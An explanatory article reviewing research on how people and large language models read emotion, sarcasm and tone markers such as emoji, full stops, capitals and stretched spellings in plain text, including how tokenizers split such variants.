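# Whether large language models can read emotion and irony in plain text

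## What is lost when speech becomes text

Large language models, which run products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text how to continue or answer a piece of writing. People write to them about their work, health and marriages, and also give them other people's messages to sort, summarise or answer. When the input is plain text, the model must work out from the typed characters alone how the writer feels and whether they mean what they wrote. People do the same when they read e-mails and text messages, so they are a natural, if imperfect, benchmark for the models.

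A colleague who writes "Great, another meeting" may be pleased because the last meeting won the team its budget, or annoyed because this is the fourth one since Monday. The text is the same in both cases, and a reader who leans towards the second interpretation is relying mostly on background knowledge about meetings.

### What the voice and the face would have added

A listener would also hear the remark's prosody, meaning its pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses. According to *Good vibrations*, a review of research on how voices express positive emotions, a happy voice is typically higher and louder than a neutral one, and varies more in both pitch and loudness. In *What's a Little Sarcasm Between Friends*, Caucci, Kreuz and Buder compared spontaneous sarcastic remarks from recorded conversations with literal ones of matching syllables and stress. The sarcastic remarks were slower and quieter,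 with more varied pitch, and friends marked their sarcasm more strongly than strangers did. So a high, loud "great" would suggest that the colleague is pleased, while a slow, quiet one would suggest that they are fed up.

That is only a tendency. *The importance of intonation for children's understanding of verbal irony* summarises other research on English that describes ironic remarks as slower, louder and lower in pitch, so the two accounts agree on speed but contradict each other on loudness. Some speakers also give no vocal cue. *Impact of Acute Sleep Deprivation on Sarcasm Detection* notes that listeners can detect sarcasm from intonation alone, except when the sarcasm is dry.

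*What Do You Mean by That?!*, a study of brain responses to tone of voice, distinguishes two kinds of prosody. Emotional prosody conveys how the speaker feels. Attitudinal prosody conveys a stance, such as sarcasm, that can change what the sentence means. Writing removes both, so the reader has to infer whether the writer is being ironic, as well as the writer's affect, meaning the emotion or mood that the writer feels or expresses.

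Irony is saying something whose intended meaning differs from, and often reverses, its literal meaning. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, usually to mock or criticise, though friends also use it to be kind. *Cross-cultural nuances in sarcasm comprehension* gives an example in which someone insists they have no talent for basketball, then wins a tournament, and a friend tells them they are hopeless at the game. D'Arcey (2020), in *Evidence for Diverse Forms of Sarcasm*, points out that most researchers find the two terms hard to tell apart and that "sarcasm" may be replacing "irony" in ordinary speech. Many of the datasets for testing language models treat the words as interchangeable.

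Recognising irony takes several inferences at once. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) illustrates them with a spectator who calls a disastrous opera debut brilliant. The listener has to infer that the speaker thinks the performance was terrible, that the speaker wants to mock or perhaps console, and that the mismatch between words and facts is deliberate. The speaker must also expect the listener to notice the mismatch, which separates irony from lying. An employee who says "Great, another meeting" to the manager who called it is not being ironic if they dislike the meeting but hope the manager believes them.

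None of these inferences strictly needs sound. *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements in Spanish speakers* reports an experiment in which a clash between the remark and its context was the best cue to irony. An ironic voice or face also led people to the right answer, and did so faster. A close colleague who knows about the four meetings therefore loses relatively little when the remark arrives as text, while a stranger or a model given only the message loses more.

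*No way!* (Larson, Collins and Davidenko, 2015) tested how well people recognise sarcasm in remarks without context. An actor was filmed performing 45 phrases both sincerely and sarcastically, and the study kept 16 that were ambiguous in themselves but identifiable from the full recording. Participants classified 91% of the performances correctly with sound and picture, 82% with sound alone and 80% with picture alone, where guessing would give about 50%. The voice and the face seem to carry much the same information, so losing one of them reduces accuracy only slightly, but text loses both. These phrases were performed, though, and were chosen because people could identify them, so the figures may not hold for everyday sarcasm.

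### How well people expect to be understood, and how well they are

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known test of how e-mail affects tone. In one of its five experiments, participants wrote each other sincere and sarcastic comments about ten topics, and the recipients had to tell which were which. The writers thought they were getting their meaning across about 97% of the time, but D'Arcey reports that the actual figure was 85%. The gap was smaller when people spoke their comments.

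Readers were fairly accurate, at 85%, but writers had expected about 97%. Kruger and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of stepping outside one's own perspective. A writer who intends sarcasm "hears" the sentence sarcastically while typing it and finds it hard to imagine a reader who does not. In the last of the five experiments, participants e-mailed five jokes to another participant and greatly overestimated how funny the recipient would find them.

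Later studies support the finding of overconfidence more clearly than any particular error rate. Riordan and Trichtinger (2017), in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, ran three experiments on reading emotion in e-mails and found that both writers and readers were more confident than their accuracy justified. Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, asked students to convey 22 emotions, such as disgust, in text messages without naming them. Recipients who supplied their own word for the emotion were right 20% of the time under strict scoring, which counted "mad" as wrong for "angry". Recipients who chose from a list were right 50% of the time, against about 5% by chance. Senders' confidence was unrelated to whether recipients identified the emotion.

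When recipients in that study misidentified an emotion, they still usually recognized its valence (whether it was positive or negative). This was true of 85% of the errors in the first experiment and 91% in the second. Readers can apparently tell from text that something bad has happened much more easily than they can tell whether the writer is ashamed or afraid. Irony is dangerous because a reader who misses it in "Great, another meeting" gets the valence backwards, a mistake that readers of sincere messages seldom make.

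*I get u* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) disputes the view of e-mail as a source of misunderstanding and concludes that people convey tone in everyday messages quite successfully. Pollmann and Roos collected real messages between people who knew each other and asked both sides to rate them from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). For 171 text messages, mostly replies to a friend's invitation, senders intended an average of 7.39 and receivers perceived 7.25. For 61 e-mails from work or study, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07. Neither difference was statistically significant, and emoji had no measurable effect on the gap.

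The result counts against the popular belief that readers take messages to be nastier than the writer intended. It is weaker evidence on whether a given reader gets a given message right, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Senders' and receivers' ratings of the same message correlated at only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for e-mails. The published figures for the texts imply that the gap between the two ratings of a message has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, even though almost all ratings were near 7. That narrow range also lowers the correlations, so they may understate how well people do across a wider spread of moods. The harder e-mails may also have dropped out, since receivers rated all 361 e-mails at 6.62 on average but rated the 61 whose senders replied to the survey at 7.07.

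Sarcasm seems far harder to detect when nobody has announced it. D'Arcey cites a study by Kellner and Schober of posts on a fashion forum, in which readers agreed with the writers on sarcastic intent less than 10% of the time, although readers who resembled the writers did better. People also struggle to find sarcasm when they can hear the speaker's voice and see their face. In D'Arcey's own experiment, 39 pairs of students talked face to face for ten minutes about badly dressed celebrities, then watched the recording in separate rooms and marked every sarcastic remark, their own and their partner's. The number of sarcastic remarks they attributed to their partner was unrelated to the number their partner reported (a correlation of 0.01), but it did correlate with the number they marked as their own (0.55).

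These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. Participants do well when they know that every item is either sincere or sarcastic and only have to choose. They do badly when they have to notice sarcasm amid ordinary talk, and what they notice depends partly on their own habits. "Human accuracy" at reading irony can therefore be 85% or under 10% depending on the task, so anyone comparing a model with people needs to know which task the people did.

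### How a language model reads

Software first splits the text given to a language model into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through many layers of calculation, and each layer adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens before it. By the end, the numbers for "meeting" in "Great, another meeting" differ from those in "Sorry, another meeting", and the model uses the last token's numbers to assign a probability to every token that might come next.

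A model is trained by predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text and correcting its errors. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a huge number of times.

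A language model can learn something about sarcasm from predicting text, without being told about it. People online often follow a line like "Great, another meeting" with a complaint that an e-mail would have done. A model whose internal numbers reflect the sarcasm will give that complaint a higher probability and incur a smaller penalty, so training favours such models. But the sarcastic posts in its training text usually lack the writer's voice and any statement of what the writer meant. Novels are a partial exception, since a narrator may mention that somebody spoke drily. Because the model is trained to predict whatever text comes next, it also learns to predict earnest replies from users who took a sarcastic post at face value.

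Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then on judgements of its own answers by people or other models, which makes answers that score well more likely. A program can often check whether an answer about arithmetic or computer code is right, but there is usually no such check for "is my sister angry with me?", and the person judging that answer also has to guess from the text what the sister meant.

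### Whose meaning counts

Saying that a model "understands" a sarcastic message can mean that it identifies what the author meant or that it agrees with readers about what the author meant. Studies often merge the two. When readers supply the answers for a test, a model could get a perfect score while misreading the author wherever the readers do, and a model that read authors better than people can would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with the readers.

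The answers in such a test are called labels, and they can come from the writer or from readers. An author label is the writer's own statement of what a message meant or expressed. It is the most direct evidence of intention, but it depends on the writer's memory and honesty, and researchers have to find the writer and ask. A reader label is the judgement of another person or a model. Reader labels are easier to get, and researchers commonly take a majority vote among several people, which hides their disagreement.

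Hashtags make it possible to label sarcasm without asking the author. Researchers collect posts with a hashtag such as #sarcasm, delete the hashtag, and treat the remaining text as sarcastic. The label comes from the author, but most people do not announce their sarcasm, and those who do may be the ones who feared that readers would miss it. Posts with these hashtags are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Sarcastic posts without a hashtag are also mislabeled as sincere.

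*Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) includes a set of 701 tweets that allows a direct comparison between intended and perceived sarcasm. Three people labeled each tweet by majority vote, and many of the tweets also had a sarcasm hashtag from their author.

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author used a sarcasm hashtag | 190 | 217 |
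| Author used no such hashtag | 2 | 292 |

We can also use the table to define the scores that studies of language models report, treating the hashtag as the correct label and the readers as the judge being tested.

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge gets right: (190 + 292) / 701, or 0.69.
- Precision is the share of the judge's "sarcastic" verdicts that are correct: 190 / 192, or 0.99.
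- Recall is the share of the truly sarcastic items that the judge finds: 190 / 407, or 0.47.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.63. The harmonic mean stays low if either of the two is low.
- Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Given how often hashtags appear and how often readers say "sarcastic", the two would agree on 46.4% of tweets by luck. They actually agree on 68.8%. Kappa is the gain over luck divided by the largest possible gain, (0.688 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464), or 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

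Readers almost never saw sarcasm where the author had not flagged it with a hashtag, but they missed more than half of the sarcasm the author had flagged. Accuracy alone would hide this difference. F1 can also mislead, because a program that called all 701 tweets sarcastic would score 0.73 against the hashtags, higher than the human readers' score, although its kappa would be 0. If the readers' labels are treated as correct and the hashtags are scored against them, precision and recall swap while accuracy, F1 and kappa stay the same. These measures therefore do not show whether the author or the reader was right about a tweet.

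The choice of label also changes what a program can learn. Oprea and Magdy built small, now obsolete neural networks that guessed whether a tweet was sarcastic from its author's earlier tweets, without seeing the tweet itself. The best F1 score was 0.92 on a separate collection of about 27,000 tweets labelled by hashtag, and 0.55 on the 701 tweets labelled by readers. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled those 701 tweets by hashtag, the best score rose to 0.83. Some of that rise may have come from the increase in tweets counted as sarcastic, from 192 to 407, since F1 depends on their share of the total. Oprea and Magdy take the results as a sign that an author's history predicts whether the author intends sarcasm, but not whether other people will read the tweet as sarcastic. That history may also predict whether the author habitually types #sarcasm.

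## How people use emoji, punctuation and capitals to show tone

The colleague who wrote "Great, another meeting" could also have typed "GREAT, another meeting!!!" or "Great, another meeting 🙄". These additions are tone markers, meaning emoji, emoticons, punctuation marks, runs of capitals and stretched spellings that a writer uses to show feeling or intent. An emoji is a pictorial character, such as 🙂, while an emoticon is made of ordinary characters, such as :-). Tone markers partly make up for the missing voice and face, but readers often disagree about what a marker means, and sarcastic and sincere writers use many of the same ones.

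### Kinds of tone marker

For *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) collected 118 English posts from X (formerly Twitter) that contained at least one marker, and sorted the markers using categories from research on non-verbal communication. Some markers stand in for body language and others for vocal cues.

| Replaces | Kind | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Body and face | Movement | \*kicks\* |
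| | Touch | \*hugs\* |
| | Eyes | ;) or \*squints\* |
| | Facial expression | XD, emoji faces |
| | Feeling shown without a face | a heart emoji |
| Voice | Vocal sounds | LOL, ugh, hmmm |
| | Loudness | YES!, ??? |
| | Pitch and rhythm | ooOoOoh!, heyyyy |

The categories overlap. For example, "heyyyy" suggests both a drawn-out sound and a change of pitch. Kumar and Jaidka also turned the categories into search patterns that a program can run over large numbers of posts. One pattern finds any character typed three or more times in a row. Another finds words in capitals, though early versions wrongly counted acronyms as shouting.

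Written markers of tone only loosely resemble speech. A speaker can raise their voice by any amount, while a writer has to choose between "no" and "NO". Capitals may express enthusiasm or anger, and a stretched vowel may be affectionate or mocking, so a reader who notices a marker still has to work out what it means.

### An experiment with 513 readers

Kumar and Jaidka then tested whether markers help people identify a writer's emotion. They used posts from Vent, a social network whose users tag each post with their mood, and treated the writer's tag as the correct answer. Each of 513 English-speaking users of X saw 32 posts, eight of each type: literal with markers, literal without markers, sarcastic with markers and sarcastic without markers. For each post, participants picked the writer's emotion from a short list that also included "unsure" and "no emotion".

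Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, sorted the posts into literal and sarcastic, and two researchers checked its decisions. Nobody had asked the writers whether they were being sarcastic, so the experiment combines the writers' own emotion labels with sarcasm labels from readers.

Kumar and Jaidka first compared each participant's scores across the four types of post. They report that markers added 1.32 correct answers out of 8 on literal posts and 0.92 on sarcastic ones. They also fitted a regression, which estimates the chance of each answer while allowing for differences between participants and between emotions. It gives a less favourable picture of the sarcastic posts:

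| | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal posts: correct emotion | 56% | 69% |
| Sarcastic posts: correct emotion | 51% | 38% |
| Literal posts: "unsure" | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Sarcastic posts: "unsure" | 17.9% | 21.5% |

The two analyses agree about literal posts, where a gain of 13 percentage points equals about one more correct answer out of 8. For sarcastic posts, the regression implies about one *fewer* correct answer, but the reported result is a gain of 0.92, which may have the wrong sign. The paper's appendix gives the difference as −0.92 and lists the two conditions in the opposite order from the literal comparison. Taken at face value, that means readers gave 0.92 fewer correct answers when posts had markers, which is close to what the regression predicts.

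Even so, the experiment does not establish that markers make sarcasm harder to read, because the regression's 95% confidence intervals overlap. The interval is 33% to 69% for sarcastic posts without markers and 30% to 46% for those with them. The safest conclusion is that markers help people read literal posts, but the experiment provides no good evidence that they help with sarcastic ones.

The size of the benefit on literal posts is also uncertain. Kumar and Jaidka describe the posts without markers as the same posts with the markers removed, but the two sample items they publish are different posts. For "singing is a wonderful remedy", 355 of 489 participants chose the right answer, "calm". For "My cat cuddled with me and I feel better. I love caaaats", followed by hearts, only 196 of 489 chose "happy". Most of the rest were unsure, saw no emotion, or chose "amused" or "nervous". Posts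 evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so if the conditions generally contained different posts, some of the benefit may have come from the posts rather than the markers.

The markers helped most with happiness, surprise and fear, and less with sadness and anger. Kumar and Jaidka suggest that sad and angry people tend to make their feelings clear in the words themselves.

### How readers reason about markers

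Kumar and Jaidka held six text-only group discussions of twelve posts to find out how readers use markers. The 25 participants used X frequently and were 25 years old on average.

Participants were more confident when several markers suggested the same feeling. In a post about finishing *Fahrenheit 451*, they took "DAMN" and an emoji together as clear signs that the writer was impressed, not annoyed. Markers could also suggest mixed feelings. When a post combined "EXAAAAAAAAAMS" with a crying face, participants inferred sadness from the face and frustration or panic from the stretched letters.

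Some participants suspected sarcasm when a post had many markers. One writer announced that a record player had arrived, using a row of emoji and thanking FedEx in capitals. One participant thought the extra emoji showed strong emotion, while another said they would mostly use that many when being sarcastic. If readers differ on how many markers are too many, that would help explain why people in the main experiment were so often unsure about sarcastic posts with markers.

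Participants also drew conclusions from missing markers. In discussing the post "When the guy you like starts talking to another girl..", one argued that an angry writer would have used capitals and angry emoji, and the group settled on disappointment or resigned sadness. This reasoning depends on how people on X usually write, and could mislead readers about someone who never uses capitals, even when furious.

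Participants tended to interpret unclear posts more negatively than the writers themselves had labelled them. They suspected some self-deprecating writers of fishing for compliments or bragging. Pollmann and Roos's receivers showed no such tendency, but they knew the senders, and the messages were mostly friendly. The focus groups discussed strangers' posts, several of them unhappy, and a moderator asked them to look for emotions. People may interpret ambiguous messages more charitably when they come from friends than from strangers, though neither study tested this directly.

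### Full stops and single words

A one-word text message does not need a full stop, because the bubble shows where the message ends. A reader who sees a full stop there may assume the sender added it for a reason.

In *Texting insincerely* (2016), Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues at Binghamton University tested whether a full stop changes how sincere a reply seems. They had 126 undergraduates read 16 exchanges, either as text messages or as handwritten notes. The students judged replies such as "yup." less sincere than "yup" in text messages, but the full stop made no difference in handwritten notes (summarised by the writers' association AWP in *Punctuation Can Influence Meaning of Text Messages*). Houghton, Upadhyay and Klin followed this up in 2018 with one-word answers to invitations. According to Binghamton University, the full stop changed how people understood positive answers such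 as "yeah", negative ones such as "nope" and noncommittal ones such as "maybe".

The effect of a final full stop fades as messages get longer. *Is the period really "pissed"?* describes an experiment in which 200 Australian undergraduates read 30 exchanges and rated how the friend who sent the last message felt. A final full stop made messages of one word or three to four words seem more negative. It had no significant effect in messages of six to eight words, presumably because readers expect a longer sentence to have one.

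Poirier, Cook and Klin (2025) studied more conspicuous ways of breaking up a message in *Read. This. Slowly*. In three experiments, undergraduates read short messages that already expressed frustration, disgust or, in the second experiment, anger. They rated the strength of the emotion from 1 to 7.

- With a full stop after every word ("No. Just. Go."), the average rating from 80 participants was 5.45, against 5.13 for the same words without full stops.
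- With each word in its own message bubble, the average from 60 participants was 5.89, against 5.65 for a single bubble.
- With each word on its own line inside one bubble, 78 participants gave no significantly different ratings.

The third result suggests that a message doesn't seem more emotional just because it takes up more of the screen. Poirier and colleagues think readers may "hear" a pause between the words, but they did not measure reading times, which might have shown whether people slow down. Alternatively, the full stops and separate bubbles might just add emphasis.

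The effect of the full stops was only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, though Poirier and colleagues call it very large because it was consistent across messages. People rated the messages above 5 without any special punctuation, so most of the emotion they saw came from the words. All the test messages were negative, so the experiments did not test whether "Best. Day. Ever." makes a writer seem happier. Klin adds in Binghamton University's *This. Is. Serious* that readers may respond differently in more formal settings, such as messages between an employee and a boss.

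### Winks and other signs of sarcasm

Thompson and Filik's *Sarcasm in written communication* (2016) reports two experiments on how people mark sarcasm. In the first, 51 people received short text conversations between themselves and a friend, and had to make the last comment clearly literal or clearly sarcastic without changing its words. They added an emoticon to 88% of sarcastic comments and 51% of literal ones. In the second, 113 other people wrote the last comment in their own words. They used emoticons less often, in 51% of sarcastic comments and 18% of literal ones.

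In Thompson and Filik's experiments, participants used the wink ;) and the tongue :p almost exclusively for sarcasm, while the plain smile mostly accompanied sincere praise. The ellipsis (...) was less specific to sarcasm. In the first experiment, it appeared in 77% of sarcastic criticism, but also in 52% of literal criticism and only 6% of literal praise. Thompson and Filik conclude that writers use it mainly to soften criticism, whether or not the criticism is sarcastic.

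These participants were trying to be clear, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people mark sarcasm when nobody has told them to. They also don't measure whether readers understand the marks. Garcia, Țurcan and colleagues tested readers' understanding in *Emoji as a Tool to Aid the Comprehension of Written Sarcasm* (2022), with 48 people aged 18 to 28 and 48 aged 65 to 81. In one of the 48 scenarios, Sky sees Erin looking scruffy at a party and texts her, "I see you made an effort". In other versions Erin looks smart, or Sky writes that Erin didn't make much effort, so the comment can be sincere or sarcastic, and kind or unkind. Half of the comments ended with a winking emoji. Participants rated how the recipient would interpret the comment, and Garcia and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 1 (literally) to 8 (sarcastically).

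| Comment | Younger, no wink | Younger, wink | Older, no wink | Older, wink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic criticism | 5.89 | 6.37 | 4.47 | 6.38 |
| Literal criticism | 2.00 | 3.01 | 1.57 | 3.39 |
| Sarcastic praise | 5.41 | 6.57 | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Literal praise | 2.21 | 3.07 | 1.41 | 3.12 |

When sarcastic comments had no winking face, older people rated them near the middle of the scale, well below younger people's ratings. The two groups gave similar ratings when the comments included one. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the wink can make up for an age-related decline in understanding sarcasm.

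A more cautious interpretation of the same table is that the wink made people readier to see sarcasm but hardly improved their ability to tell sarcastic comments from sincere ones. Every kind of comment seemed more sarcastic with a wink, including the sincere ones. For older people, the gap between sarcastic and literal criticism was 2.90 points without the wink and 2.99 with it. For younger people, it shrank from 3.89 to 3.36.

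This result is partly due to the design, which attached winks to sincere and sarcastic comments equally often. Thompson and Filik's participants almost never put a wink on a sincere comment. So in ordinary messages, at least between friends, a wink is probably a more reliable sign of sarcasm than this experiment suggests. A wink can also be flirtatious, which none of these scenarios tested.

Two other experiments from the group used the typed wink ;-) and had less consistent results. Garcia and colleagues report that *Sarcasm and emoticons* (Filik, Țurcan and colleagues, 2015) found that the wink made young adults see more sarcasm in literal comments but had no effect on comments that the context already made sarcastic. *The Role of Emoticons in Sarcasm Comprehension in Younger and Older Adults* (Howman and Filik, 2020) used remarks that were ambiguous even in context, such as "But you're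 so quick though", and ended them with either a wink or a full stop. The wink led 28 younger adults to choose the sarcastic interpretation more often, but it did not do so for 28 adults aged 65 to 76.

It is unclear why older people responded so strongly to the wink in one study and not in the other. Garcia and colleagues point out that their scenarios had a correct answer, while Howman and Filik's measured only a preference. The emoji may also be easier to recognise than the emoticon. Recruitment could also matter, because Garcia and colleagues found their older participants through social media, while Howman and Filik used a university's volunteer database.

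Howman and Filik also tracked their participants' eye movements. When the text had a wink instead of a full stop, people read the earlier part faster, then spent longer on the words around the wink. They seem to have noticed the wink early, moved their eyes towards it, and then needed time to reconcile it with a remark that looked like a compliment.

### The same mark from a different sender

How much should an emoticon change a reader's mind about whether a message is sarcastic? Thompson and Filik's second experiment allows a rough calculation. Participants used emoticons in 51% of sarcastic comments and 18% of literal ones, so an emoticon was 2.8 times as likely in a sarcastic comment. By Bayes' rule, seeing one should multiply the odds of sarcasm by 2.8:

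odds of sarcasm after seeing the emoticon = 2.8 × odds before

If one in ten of a sender's messages is sarcastic, the odds go from 1:9 to 2.8:9, a probability of 24%. If half are sarcastic, the probability rises to 74%. The multiplier of 2.8 also depends on the sender, and would be larger for a wink from somebody who saves winks for sarcasm. It would be 1 for somebody who ends every message with an emoticon, because the emoticon is then no evidence either way. Similarly, the full stop in "yup." should worry a reader less if the sender always punctuates.

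Culture and age can change a marker's meaning more drastically. The English speakers in Thompson and Filik's study used the smile mostly for sincere praise. According to Cui's *Respecting the Old and Loving the Young* (2022), researchers have described the smiling emoji as a marker of sarcasm in China. *Is That a Genuine Smile?* (2024) reports that the emoji made sarcastic statements seem more sarcastic to Chinese teenagers and people in their twenties. A young Chinese reader could therefore see mockery in a smile that a British sender meant warmly.

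To judge tone from emoji, punctuation or capitals, a reader needs to know or guess who is writing, how that person usually writes and what is normal on the platform. A language model given only a single message has to rely on how people write in general, and the smiling emoji may not have one general meaning that fits both British and Chinese senders.

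## How models read capitals, punctuation and stretched spelling

Software cuts a message such as "GREAT, another meeting!!!" into tokens and gives the language model a number for each one, so the model does not receive the letters and exclamation marks themselves. Whether it can tell "GREAT" from "great" depends on how the software cuts up the text and what the model has learned about the tokens.

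### From characters to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Programmers usually write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. In UTF-8, the most common way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, and a capital letter has a different byte from its lowercase form.

| Text | Bytes |
|---|---|
| great | 67 72 65 61 74 |
| GREAT | 47 52 45 41 54 |
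| greeeat | 67 72 65 65 65 61 74 |
| :-) | 3A 2D 29 |
| 🙂 | F0 9F 99 82 |

The emoji 🙂 takes four bytes in UTF-8. Its Unicode number is 1F642 in hexadecimal, or 000 011111 011001 000010 in binary. UTF-8 puts each group of digits in its own byte, after the prefixes 11110, 10, 10 and 10. The result is 11110000 10011111 10011001 10000010, or F0 9F 99 82 in hexadecimal.

The eye-rolling emoji 🙄 is encoded as F0 9F 99 84, which differs from the smile's encoding only in the last byte, so a model gets no information from the bytes themselves about which face is friendly and which is fed up.

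### From bytes to tokens

Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding to group bytes into tokens. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4 among them. Before training a model, its developers run the method on a large sample of text. It starts with single bytes, joins a pair of neighbours that often occur together into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and GPT-4o's has about 200,000.

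Each join becomes a rule, and the tokenizer later applies the rules to new text. Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned only these four, in this order:

1. g + r → gr
2. e + a → ea
3. ea + t → eat
4. gr + eat → great

The word "great" becomes a single token. The stretched spelling "greeeat" becomes four tokens, "gr", "e", "e" and "eat", because the two extra e's separate "gr" from "eat", so the last rule cannot apply. "GREAT" stays in five pieces because none of the rules cover capitals.

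Real tokenizers have many thousands of rules, including some for capitals, but they still tend to split common spellings into fewer pieces than unusual ones. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3, whose tokenizer keeps "running" whole but cuts "RUNNING" into RUN and NING, and "RuNnInG" into Ru, N, n, In and G.

The model then receives only the tokens' numbers. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "thanks" is number 27547, while "Thing" is split into "T" and "hing", numbers 51 and 722, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a model has to learn from text that RUN and NING together spell the same word as "running".

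Punctuation usually gets its own tokens. Most tokenizers split text into word-like units before applying the joining rules, which cannot join tokens from different units. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of "I'm fine.", which splits into "I", "'m", "fine" and the full stop. The full stop in "yup." therefore reaches the model as a separate token.

Wegmann and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their tokenizers. How the tokenizer split text into word-like units affected performance most. The best tokenizer for tasks about meaning also differed from the best one for tasks about form, such as telling whether two texts have the same author. They classed sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) as a task about meaning, which spelling should not affect. Reading tone requires attention to both meaning and form, since a model has to recognise "GREAT" as the word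 "great" and also notice the capitals.

### What older software threw away

Many earlier systems removed tone markers before analysing a text. *UG18 at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Kuijper, van Lenthe and van Noord, 2018) describes a program that converted Spanish tweets to lowercase before rating their anger from 0 to 1. It gave 0.25 to an all-capitals tweet asking whether somebody wanted a physical fight, but the correct rating was 0.80. Kuijper and colleagues blame the lost capitals, although the words alone might have justified a higher rating. They found the tweet among the program's worst errors, so it doesn't show how often losing the capitals caused mistakes.

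Some developers kept part of the information. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, describe replacing "???" with a tag before deleting the punctuation. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) describes a translation system that converted words to lowercase but added a marker after each one that had been in capitals. The system could then use its training on "great" to translate "GREAT" without losing the emphasis.

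Deleting punctuation often had little effect on models' performance. *Let's Eat Grandma* (2021) found that keeping it made almost no difference to older sentiment models and sometimes lowered their accuracy. *MERBench* (2024), a set of emotion-recognition tests, also found models fairly robust to missing punctuation, except on dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. That dialogue came from the original scripts, where many lines express emotion mainly through punctuation. Tests on text with little expressive punctuation can therefore understate how useful punctuation is in text messages.

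### What models learn from the variants

Current language models normally receive capitals, stretched letters and punctuation intact. They learn what each variant signals, as they do with sarcasm, from the text that followed it in training. For example, "GREAT" may have preceded complaints more often than "great" did.

Rare variants give a model fewer examples to learn from. *perturber* (2026), a tool for testing how models react to small changes in text, lists converting emoticons to emoji as one such change because the two forms become different tokens and occur at different rates in training text. Common variants can be as ambiguous for a model as they are for people, so it has to learn how their meaning depends on the surrounding words.

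Researchers have direct evidence that capitals affect a model's internal calculations. When a model processes a token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much other tokens contribute to the result. Dillitzer and colleagues gave nine small language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, questions in which they had changed only the capitals. When they capitalised the words that contained the answer, all seven models that answer directly gave those words more attention. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, which write out their reasoning first.

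Capitals that highlighted the right answer did not reliably improve accuracy, and alternating capitals sometimes reduced it. The questions were about facts and reading comprehension, so the experiment did not test whether the models associate capitals with anger, enthusiasm or sarcasm.

### Stretched words in reviews

Wang and Dragut (2024), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, collected 850,000 sentences with repeated letters ("loooove") or punctuation ("love!!!!") from Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor reviews and from Twitter. Models had to guess from one sentence whether the whole review or tweet was positive or negative. For reviews, the star rating determined the correct answer. For comparison, Wang and Dragut randomly chose a sentence without repetition from the same review or tweet.

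The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results are history. The table shows accuracy before any training on the new dataset.

| | Sentence with repetition | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| T5 Base | 83.2% | 81.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Three people, by majority vote | 90.0% | 85.5% |

Wang and Dragut conclude that sentences with repetition are especially good guides to the sentiment of a whole text, but the evidence is modest. GPT-4 did equally well on these and the comparison sentences. People did better on the sentences with repetition, but only by 9 sentences out of 200, which could be chance. Llama 2 had the largest gain, but it was probably calling nearly every comparison sentence positive. Its accuracy of 70.4% and F1 score of 82.6% on those sentences are what a program would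 get by always answering "positive" if 70.4% of the correct answers were positive.

The comparison also cannot show that any model interpreted the repeated letters correctly, because the two sentences in each pair have different words. "I loooove my new phone case" expresses the reviewer's opinion even without the extra letters, while another sentence from the same review might only describe the delivery. A better comparison would have paired each stretched sentence with the same sentence spelled normally.

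Training on the dataset helped much more. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 reached 89.9% to 91.6% on sentences with repetition, better than GPT-4 without such training. For Llama 2, Wang and Dragut developed a method called ExpInstruct. They had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how much each word contributed to a sentence's sentiment, then trained Llama 2 on 1,600 sentences to produce these ratings and the positive or negative label. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 87.2%.

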